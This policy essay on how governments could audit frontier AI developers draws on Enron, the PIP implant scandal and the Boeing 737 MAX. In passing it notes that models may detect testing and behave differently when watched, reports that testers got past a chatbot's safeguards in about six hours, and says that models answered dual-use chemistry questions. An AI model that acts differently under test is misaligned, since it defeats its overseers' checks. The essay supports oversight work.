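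Other checks, such as those of the developer's security, its incident records and whether it followed its own framework, depend much less on how a model behaves under test. An assessor can also plant examples of bad behaviour, count how many the developer's monitoring catches, and time how quickly staff respond. A developer could do well on all of these checks and still have a dangerous model, but it would be more likely to notice the danger and contain it. A certificate based on these checks would therefore lose less of its value if the model detected that it was being tested.

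Chiodo also wants auditors to observe real use. He told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone", and that auditors need a way to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, is not convinced by having people review random conversations, because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

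Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare dangers. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including a case. Assessors also can't sample customers' conversations until after release, when the harm may already have happened. Sampling is therefore a poor substitute for tests, but it is a good way to check whether they were realistic. If a model refused 99% of a certain kind of request in tests and only 90% in real use, the assessor would know not to trust the tests.

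### Which audits a government should do itself

Unreliable methods make it harder for a government to leave assessment to private firms and only check their paperwork. To find out how governments and private firms should divide the work, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

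Stein and colleagues scored each industry on what they call *criticality*, which combines how badly the industry could harm outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how much it cost to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market.

From this pattern they derived a procedure for deciding who should do an audit:

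1. Judge how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the auditor must see very sensitive information, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints.
2. Work out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms, as long as they don't need sensitive information.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that best fits both answers.

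Private bodies do most of the testing of radio devices, because companies sell too many kinds for officials to test each one and a faulty device does relatively little harm. In nuclear cybersecurity, by contrast, public officials judge the audits, because an attack on a plant could be catastrophic, there are few operators, and the details are secret.

For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in testing for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially when testers need access to a model's inner workings. They suggest that private firms under public oversight could audit how companies are run, do most security audits, and run standard benchmarks. This divides the work by type of test rather than by type of judgement, as ARI would.

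The comparison describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work, a serious limitation that Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Aviation scored high on both criticality and public involvement, for instance, yet the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Some measures are also crude, such as the number of Google News results as an estimate of public concern.

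Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public body would need by scaling staff numbers at agencies in other industries to the US generative AI industry, then worth about $25 billion. They concluded that the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for auditing, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. Stein and colleagues call the estimate rough, and the industry has grown a great deal since.

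### The public institutes today

| Public body | Money | Staff | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | None |
| US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Less than a third as many as AISI | None |
| Evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | 36 | The Office can demand access to models and fine developers |

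Only UK AISI comes close to what Stein and colleagues recommend. The British figures come from the institute itself. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about a sixth because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

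Congress may give the centre more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments.

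The centre's bigger weakness may be its lack of influence. According to Transformer, many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But neither the government nor the companies have to listen to it. It had only a minor role when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, though it seems to have tested the technology days earlier.

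AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that the American centre found.

Politics has also disrupted the American centre. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Burns's successor had resigned three months into the job. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

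In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the US government's AI testing centre would move to the White House. ABC News later reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more prominence and money. If the critics are right, the public could not rely on the centre to report when a private assessor had been too lenient with a company the White House favoured.

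### Can governments hire the experts they need?

Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would attract talented people whom government cannot attract. Their argument has some support in the United States, where private assessors can usually pay more than the government and can hire foreigners, whereas NIST says that jobs at CAISSI require US citizenship. After what happened to Burns, a researcher might also hesitate to leave a secure job for a senior post at CAISSI.

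Britain is good evidence that governments can attract at least some people with this expertise. The leaders of its AI Security Institute (AISI) include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI has had steady funding and political support, which its American counterpart has lacked.

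Governments employ experts whom private assessors would struggle to hire. A US task force described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* includes people from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency. They may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a private assessor could not lawfully learn.

Private bodies may be able to assemble more testers than a regulator can, but a regulator that relies on them needs enough expertise to judge their work. Suppose two assessors apply for a licence. One says a model poses little biological risk because it did badly on a 5,000-question virology quiz. The other says the risk is high because 40 novices did better in a laboratory when they used the model. An official with no scientific training might prefer the quiz because it is larger, even though the laboratory study comes much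 closer to measuring the danger.

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies overseeing private auditors can employ more generalists than those that examine products themselves. This works when an auditor follows a settled procedure, because an official can check each step. Assessors of frontier AI have few settled procedures, so for now the official would have to understand the science. IFP, a think tank, argues that the US government already lacks enough experts to brief policymakers properly, partly because companies keep much of what they know about their models secret.

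A government could share the work of building tests but judge the results itself. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one attempt. Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

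Scale ran the DualChem test on about 30 models. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. The developers have not seen the questions, so they can't train their models on them. A regulator could use a secret test like this to check an assessor's work with far fewer people than a second full assessment would need. If an assessor reported that a model refused most risky chemistry questions, but it answered them in DualChem, the regulator would know something was wrong. It would still need an expert to work out whether the assessor had been careless, the questions were poor, or the model had recognised one of the tests.

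## How the assessors are themselves held to account

A regulator that catches an assessor doing careless work can usually take away its licence or accreditation. Other industries have added further controls, usually after a disaster.

### Inspecting the auditors

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in partnerships it controlled and reported profits it hadn't made. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an expert at Andersen whom its audit teams consulted on difficult questions, disputed some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in 2001. Enron went bankrupt that December.

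At the time, the large accounting firms reviewed one another, much as accreditation bodies do now. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen, and its favourable conclusion came out in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and it gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

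In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Its money comes mainly from fees on public companies, so audit firms can't cut off its funding.

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits (64 at each of the four largest firms in 2025) and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If it didn't, they record a serious deficiency (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, 2026). Suppose an auditor accepted a company's word that its warehouses held $100 million of goods and never counted any. The goods may all be there, but the auditor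 had no good reason to believe it. The PCAOB (2026) therefore warns readers of its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

A firm inspected by the PCAOB sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to contest it. The board must then publish a report, which no other US regulator with inspection powers has to do. It keeps criticisms of the firm's quality control secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, as it did with one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but investors may rely on a badly run firm in the meantime.

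There is reasonable evidence that inspections improved audits. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used differences in when inspections began for different companies, and found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the new regime. This suggests that they trusted the figures more. Neither study could count the errors that auditors missed.

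The board's own figures are harder to interpret. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, give these rates for the four largest firms:

| Year of inspection | Inspected audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
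| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The rate can fall because auditors improve or because inspectors become more lenient. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that inspectors were more lenient in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and the post estimates the probability of so large a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* (Jarvis, 2026) also reported a sharp drop in the board's fines. The board dated its reports on the four firms up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier it had dated them all the same day. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings.

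It admits this is speculation, and some evidence points the other way. The board's acting chair reported better preliminary results in 2025, before new members arrived in February 2026. According to Flook, inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. But outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential.

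### What an AI inspector would look for

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an assessor's accreditation. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of how good the audits are.

The PCAOB's basic test is whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It suits AI well because an inspector can apply it without knowing whether a model will ever cause a catastrophe. Suppose an assessor concludes that a model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus, but the file shows that the assessor asked 200 questions over two days and never tried to get past the model's refusals. The inspector would find that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, even if the conclusion happened to be correct.

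METR's October review of Anthropic would probably pass such an inspection, because METR admitted that its methods might have missed a higher risk. An assessor that declared the models safe on the same evidence would fail, so these inspections would reward assessors for admitting their doubts.

An AI inspector could usefully examine:

- test logs and transcripts, to see whether the assessor ran the tests it described and tried hard to uncover hidden abilities
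- the access the assessor requested and anything the developer refused
- every draft the developer saw, and what changed afterwards
- objections from the assessor's own staff, and what managers did about them

The last two would help to catch pressure like Enron's on Andersen. An assessor that fabricated its logs might still pass, so the inspector would also need to do some back-checks. There may be only a few dozen frontier assessments a year, so inspectors could read most of the files. Those files would contain several developers' secrets and describe the weaknesses of their safeguards, so the inspectors would have to protect them as carefully as the assessors do.

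### Liability to the people harmed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made breast implants. To save money, it filled many with a silicone gel that regulators had not approved for this use. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that PIP sold almost a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, and that there were an estimated 400,000 victims, mainly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women with the implants later had them removed.

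PIP chose its own notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. The French medicines agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, after the implants had ruptured unusually often.

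PIP went out of business, so victims sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim, partly on the ground that certification wasn't meant to protect patients. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's court what the law required of a notified body. According to the summary in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court found that the purpose of the notified body's work was to protect patients. A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if it saw evidence that a product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left each country to decide when a failure to do so entitles a patient to compensation.

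French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed the reversal in 2018. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) announced the first appeal ruling to hold TÜV liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the ruling covered more than 13,000 women at €3,000 each, or about €39 million in total.

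The Cour de cassation (2023) made TÜV's liability final in May 2023. It relied mainly on PIP's accounts, which showed that from 2002 PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and that in 2004 it bought none. TÜV's auditors had access to these accounts. They had also found serious, repeated faults in how PIP sterilised implants and handled complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The court noted that the auditors had grown steadily closer to PIP. A surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the drums of industrial gel only when it expected auditors.

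TÜV had a serious defence. PIP had deceived it, and a French court convicted PIP's founder for that deception. TÜV argued that PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier, so matching one gel to one product would have meant tracking orders, stocks and production at every audit. It also pointed out that the reported rupture rate from 2002 to 2007, about 0.04%, was normal for the industry. These points help explain why an auditor might have missed the fraud, but they are less convincing for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel.

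The litigation continued after 2023, partly because the Cour de cassation sent several cases back to an appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect. Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports another award to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British. But a victim's chance of compensation has depended on where she sued. TÜV says courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain have dismissed the claims against it.

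An AI assessor could similarly compare what a developer buys with what it reports. If a developer rented enough computing power for five large training runs but reported only three, the assessor should ask how the rest was used. The explanation might be innocent, such as failed experiments, but an assessor that never compared the figures would not know to ask.

### Deterring carelessness without driving assessors away

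The threat of lawsuits can also drive away careful assessors, because a court may blame them for a disaster they could not have foreseen. Suppose an assessor makes $1 million a year from one developer. Even if it works carefully, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs victims $10 billion. A court would wrongly blame the careful assessor for half of such disasters. If the assessor is careless, the yearly chance of disaster rises to 1 in 200, and the court always blames it.

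| Rule | Expected yearly damages, careful assessor | Expected yearly damages, careless assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability | $5 million | $50 million |
| Liability up to $500 million | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 |

Under unlimited liability, even a careful assessor expects to lose money and should refuse the work. Under immunity, which the FRONTIER Act comes close to granting, an assessor gains nothing in court by being careful. The liability cap works best in this invented example because a careful assessor still makes a profit, while a careless one loses money unless carelessness saves it more than $1.5 million.

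A cap works only if the assessor can pay, and a small firm would go bankrupt long before it paid $500 million. Medical device law dealt with this by requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state accepted liability for them. An AI assessor may struggle to buy such insurance.

Another option, which Brundage and colleagues favour, is narrow legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, provided they follow established best practices. The EU court's rule has a similar effect, because a notified body that investigates warning signs has a good defence. But that rule would be hard to apply to AI, because nearly every frontier model does something odd during testing. After a disaster, a victim's lawyer could find a warning sign in almost any assessor's files.

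Penalties can also leave too few assessors, which might make officials reluctant to revoke an IVO's licence. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and each later scandal made it harder to imagine a government closing another firm.

### Regulators that keep their own expertise

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, some of the company's employees represent the FAA. They examine designs and can issue the certificate that allows a finished aircraft to fly.

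In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had new software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off the software. The pilots couldn't regain control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) blames both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation involving about 600,000 pages of records. A House Transportation Committee (2020) summary describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.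 Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test and, according to Business Jet Traveler, no rule required it to.

The delegates failed to fill this gap. In 2016 one of them raised a concern inside Boeing but didn't pass it on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address it. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) highlights the finding that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing".

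Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months showed that the regulations needed to be fixed. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit against a weak safety framework.

The FAA defends delegation as a way to have more experts check an aircraft, and denies that it has ever let companies certify themselves. It also notes that Congress had repeatedly told it to delegate more. Congress changed direction in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA from delegating certain decisions about safety-critical design features until it had verified the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. The Act also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the FAA the final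 say over who could serve as a delegate, and prohibited managers from interfering with delegates' work.

Pressure on the delegates continued. A letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), cites a 2024 inspector general's report that mentioned 34 allegations of undue pressure. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In August 2023 FAA officials asked their superiors to return that authority to Boeing, citing steady improvement, although the agency's data showed that production quality was getting worse. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight before senior officials could approve the request.

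The inspector general told the FAA to set measurable criteria before delegating again. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that production quality over eight months had been comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the job to Boeing. These results were a much better basis for delegation than the officials' impression in 2023, but they only covered whether workers had built each aircraft correctly. The failure behind the crashes was that Boeing's employees didn't report a dangerous design, and the results couldn't show whether they would report one in future.

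Boeing's delegates are only partly comparable to AI assessors, because Boeing paid and promoted them. An outside assessor has no manager at the developer, although it may depend on the developer for fees or access. The FAA's own failures are more relevant. A regulator gains little from excellent experts if its managers overrule them to please a company, and its officials can't act on concerns that never reach them. Assessors should therefore be required to report serious concerns directly to the regulator, as they would be under the FRONTIER Act.

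An AI regulator could make the same comparison between private and official checks before delegating more work. It would learn more slowly, because a frontier developer may release four major models a year, while Boeing finishes dozens of aircraft a month.

### Limits in the US Constitution

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to a private body. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, a private body may help an agency, but the agency must keep control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives set working hours for everyone else in the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices, because a federal agency could approve, reject or change them.

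The doctrine has recently threatened FINRA, the private body that oversees stockbrokers. In 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel the broker Alpine Securities, which it accused of violating an earlier order. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), Alpine argued that if FINRA was private, Congress had given it too much power, and that if it was part of the government, the Constitution's rules on appointing officials applied to the people running its case.

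In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow victory, barring FINRA from expelling it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a broker expelled at once has to close its business, and a later SEC ruling can't bring the business back. The court didn't decide the argument about appointments.

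The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that this left FINRA's structure intact but open to future challenges. FINRA then tried to protect itself. Shumaker's *The Supreme Court Declines to Address Challenges to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings* (2025) reports that it sought to speed up a rule change the same day. The change would delay the effect of expulsions and similar penalties, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*.

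Later that month the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and telecoms companies must pay into it. A private company estimates each quarter how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the telecoms companies' contributions. The challengers argued that the private company was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the company only advised and the FCC made the decision.

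The legally safest design for AI is therefore to have an assessor report its findings and an agency decide what to do. The FRONTIER Act does this for emergency orders, since an IVO can refer a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce but can't suspend it. Hadfield and Clark's scheme looks riskier if Congress adopts it unchanged, because a private red-teaming company would decide whether a model could go on sale, with no official reviewing the decision. Thomas's industry body could suspend a model, but his supervising agency would have the final say. After the Alpine ruling, the agency might have to review any penalty a developer could not recover from before the penalty takes effect. Courts would probably worry less about a purely voluntary certificate, because a developer could do business without it.

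An agency can keep legal control and still approve whatever the assessor recommends. If five officials had to review 50 technical reports a year, they might sign nearly all of them without reading them. A court might uphold this design even though the assessor would be making the decisions.

Government control also exposes an overseer to politics. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the PCAOB's members had too much protection from dismissal and allowed the SEC to remove them at will. That made the board easier to defend in court, but its members are now more vulnerable to a change in the SEC's leadership.

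### Answering to the public

People outside the regulator can check an assessor only if they can see its record. The PCAOB's yearly reports let investors compare audit firms, but they don't show what changed between the draft and final versions. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that companies ask their auditors for the deleted findings, and that Congress do the same. An AI inspectorate could avoid some suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after an assessor objected, and why, without revealing confidential details. Assessors could publish the same count for findings they dropped after a developer objected.

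Complaints need to reach someone who can act on them. TÜV argued that the law didn't entitle it to reports of problems with implants, so it never learned about many of them. It also cited an official report that about 20 British complaints had never reached the health authorities. An AI assessor could also miss problems if users reported dangerous answers only to the developer. A public complaints office could send each serious report to the regulator, the developer and the current assessor, and record what each did about it. The office would also have to accept complaints about the assessor, including from developers that thought a finding was wrong.

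An assessor's employees may be the first to know that a manager has softened a report. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, but it probably doesn't cover people who work for an outside assessor. The state's general whistleblower law would protect an assessor's employee who reported a suspected violation of the law to officials. It might not protect someone who reported that the tests were too weak, since weak tests may not be illegal.

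Financial law is a better example to follow. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that the whistleblower protections Congress passed after Enron also cover employees of a public company's private contractors, such as its outside accountants. Someone in Carl Bass's position would now have some protection from retaliation for reporting fraud. An AI law could extend similar protection to assessors' staff. It would also need to override non-disclosure agreements when staff report to the regulator, because almost everyone who tests an unreleased model has signed one.

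People affected by an assessor's decisions usually get a say only after they have been harmed, and only if they can afford to sue. Many of PIP's victims lived in countries that had no part in choosing or supervising TÜV. The Cour de cassation let people outside the EU claim compensation because the European safety mark had also encouraged them to trust the implants. People around the world will similarly rely on AI models that an American assessor has approved.

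Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give citizens' groups a role much earlier. A chosen group would see everything the regulator saw, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to go to court. Full access would be risky for frontier AI, because the information could include a model's weights or instructions for making a weapon. But an assessor could publish the proposed scope of an assessment and invite comments before starting work. A patients' group might notice that nobody planned to test medical advice, and a bank's customers might ask about fraud. The assessor could refuse to add a subject but would have to explain why in its report.
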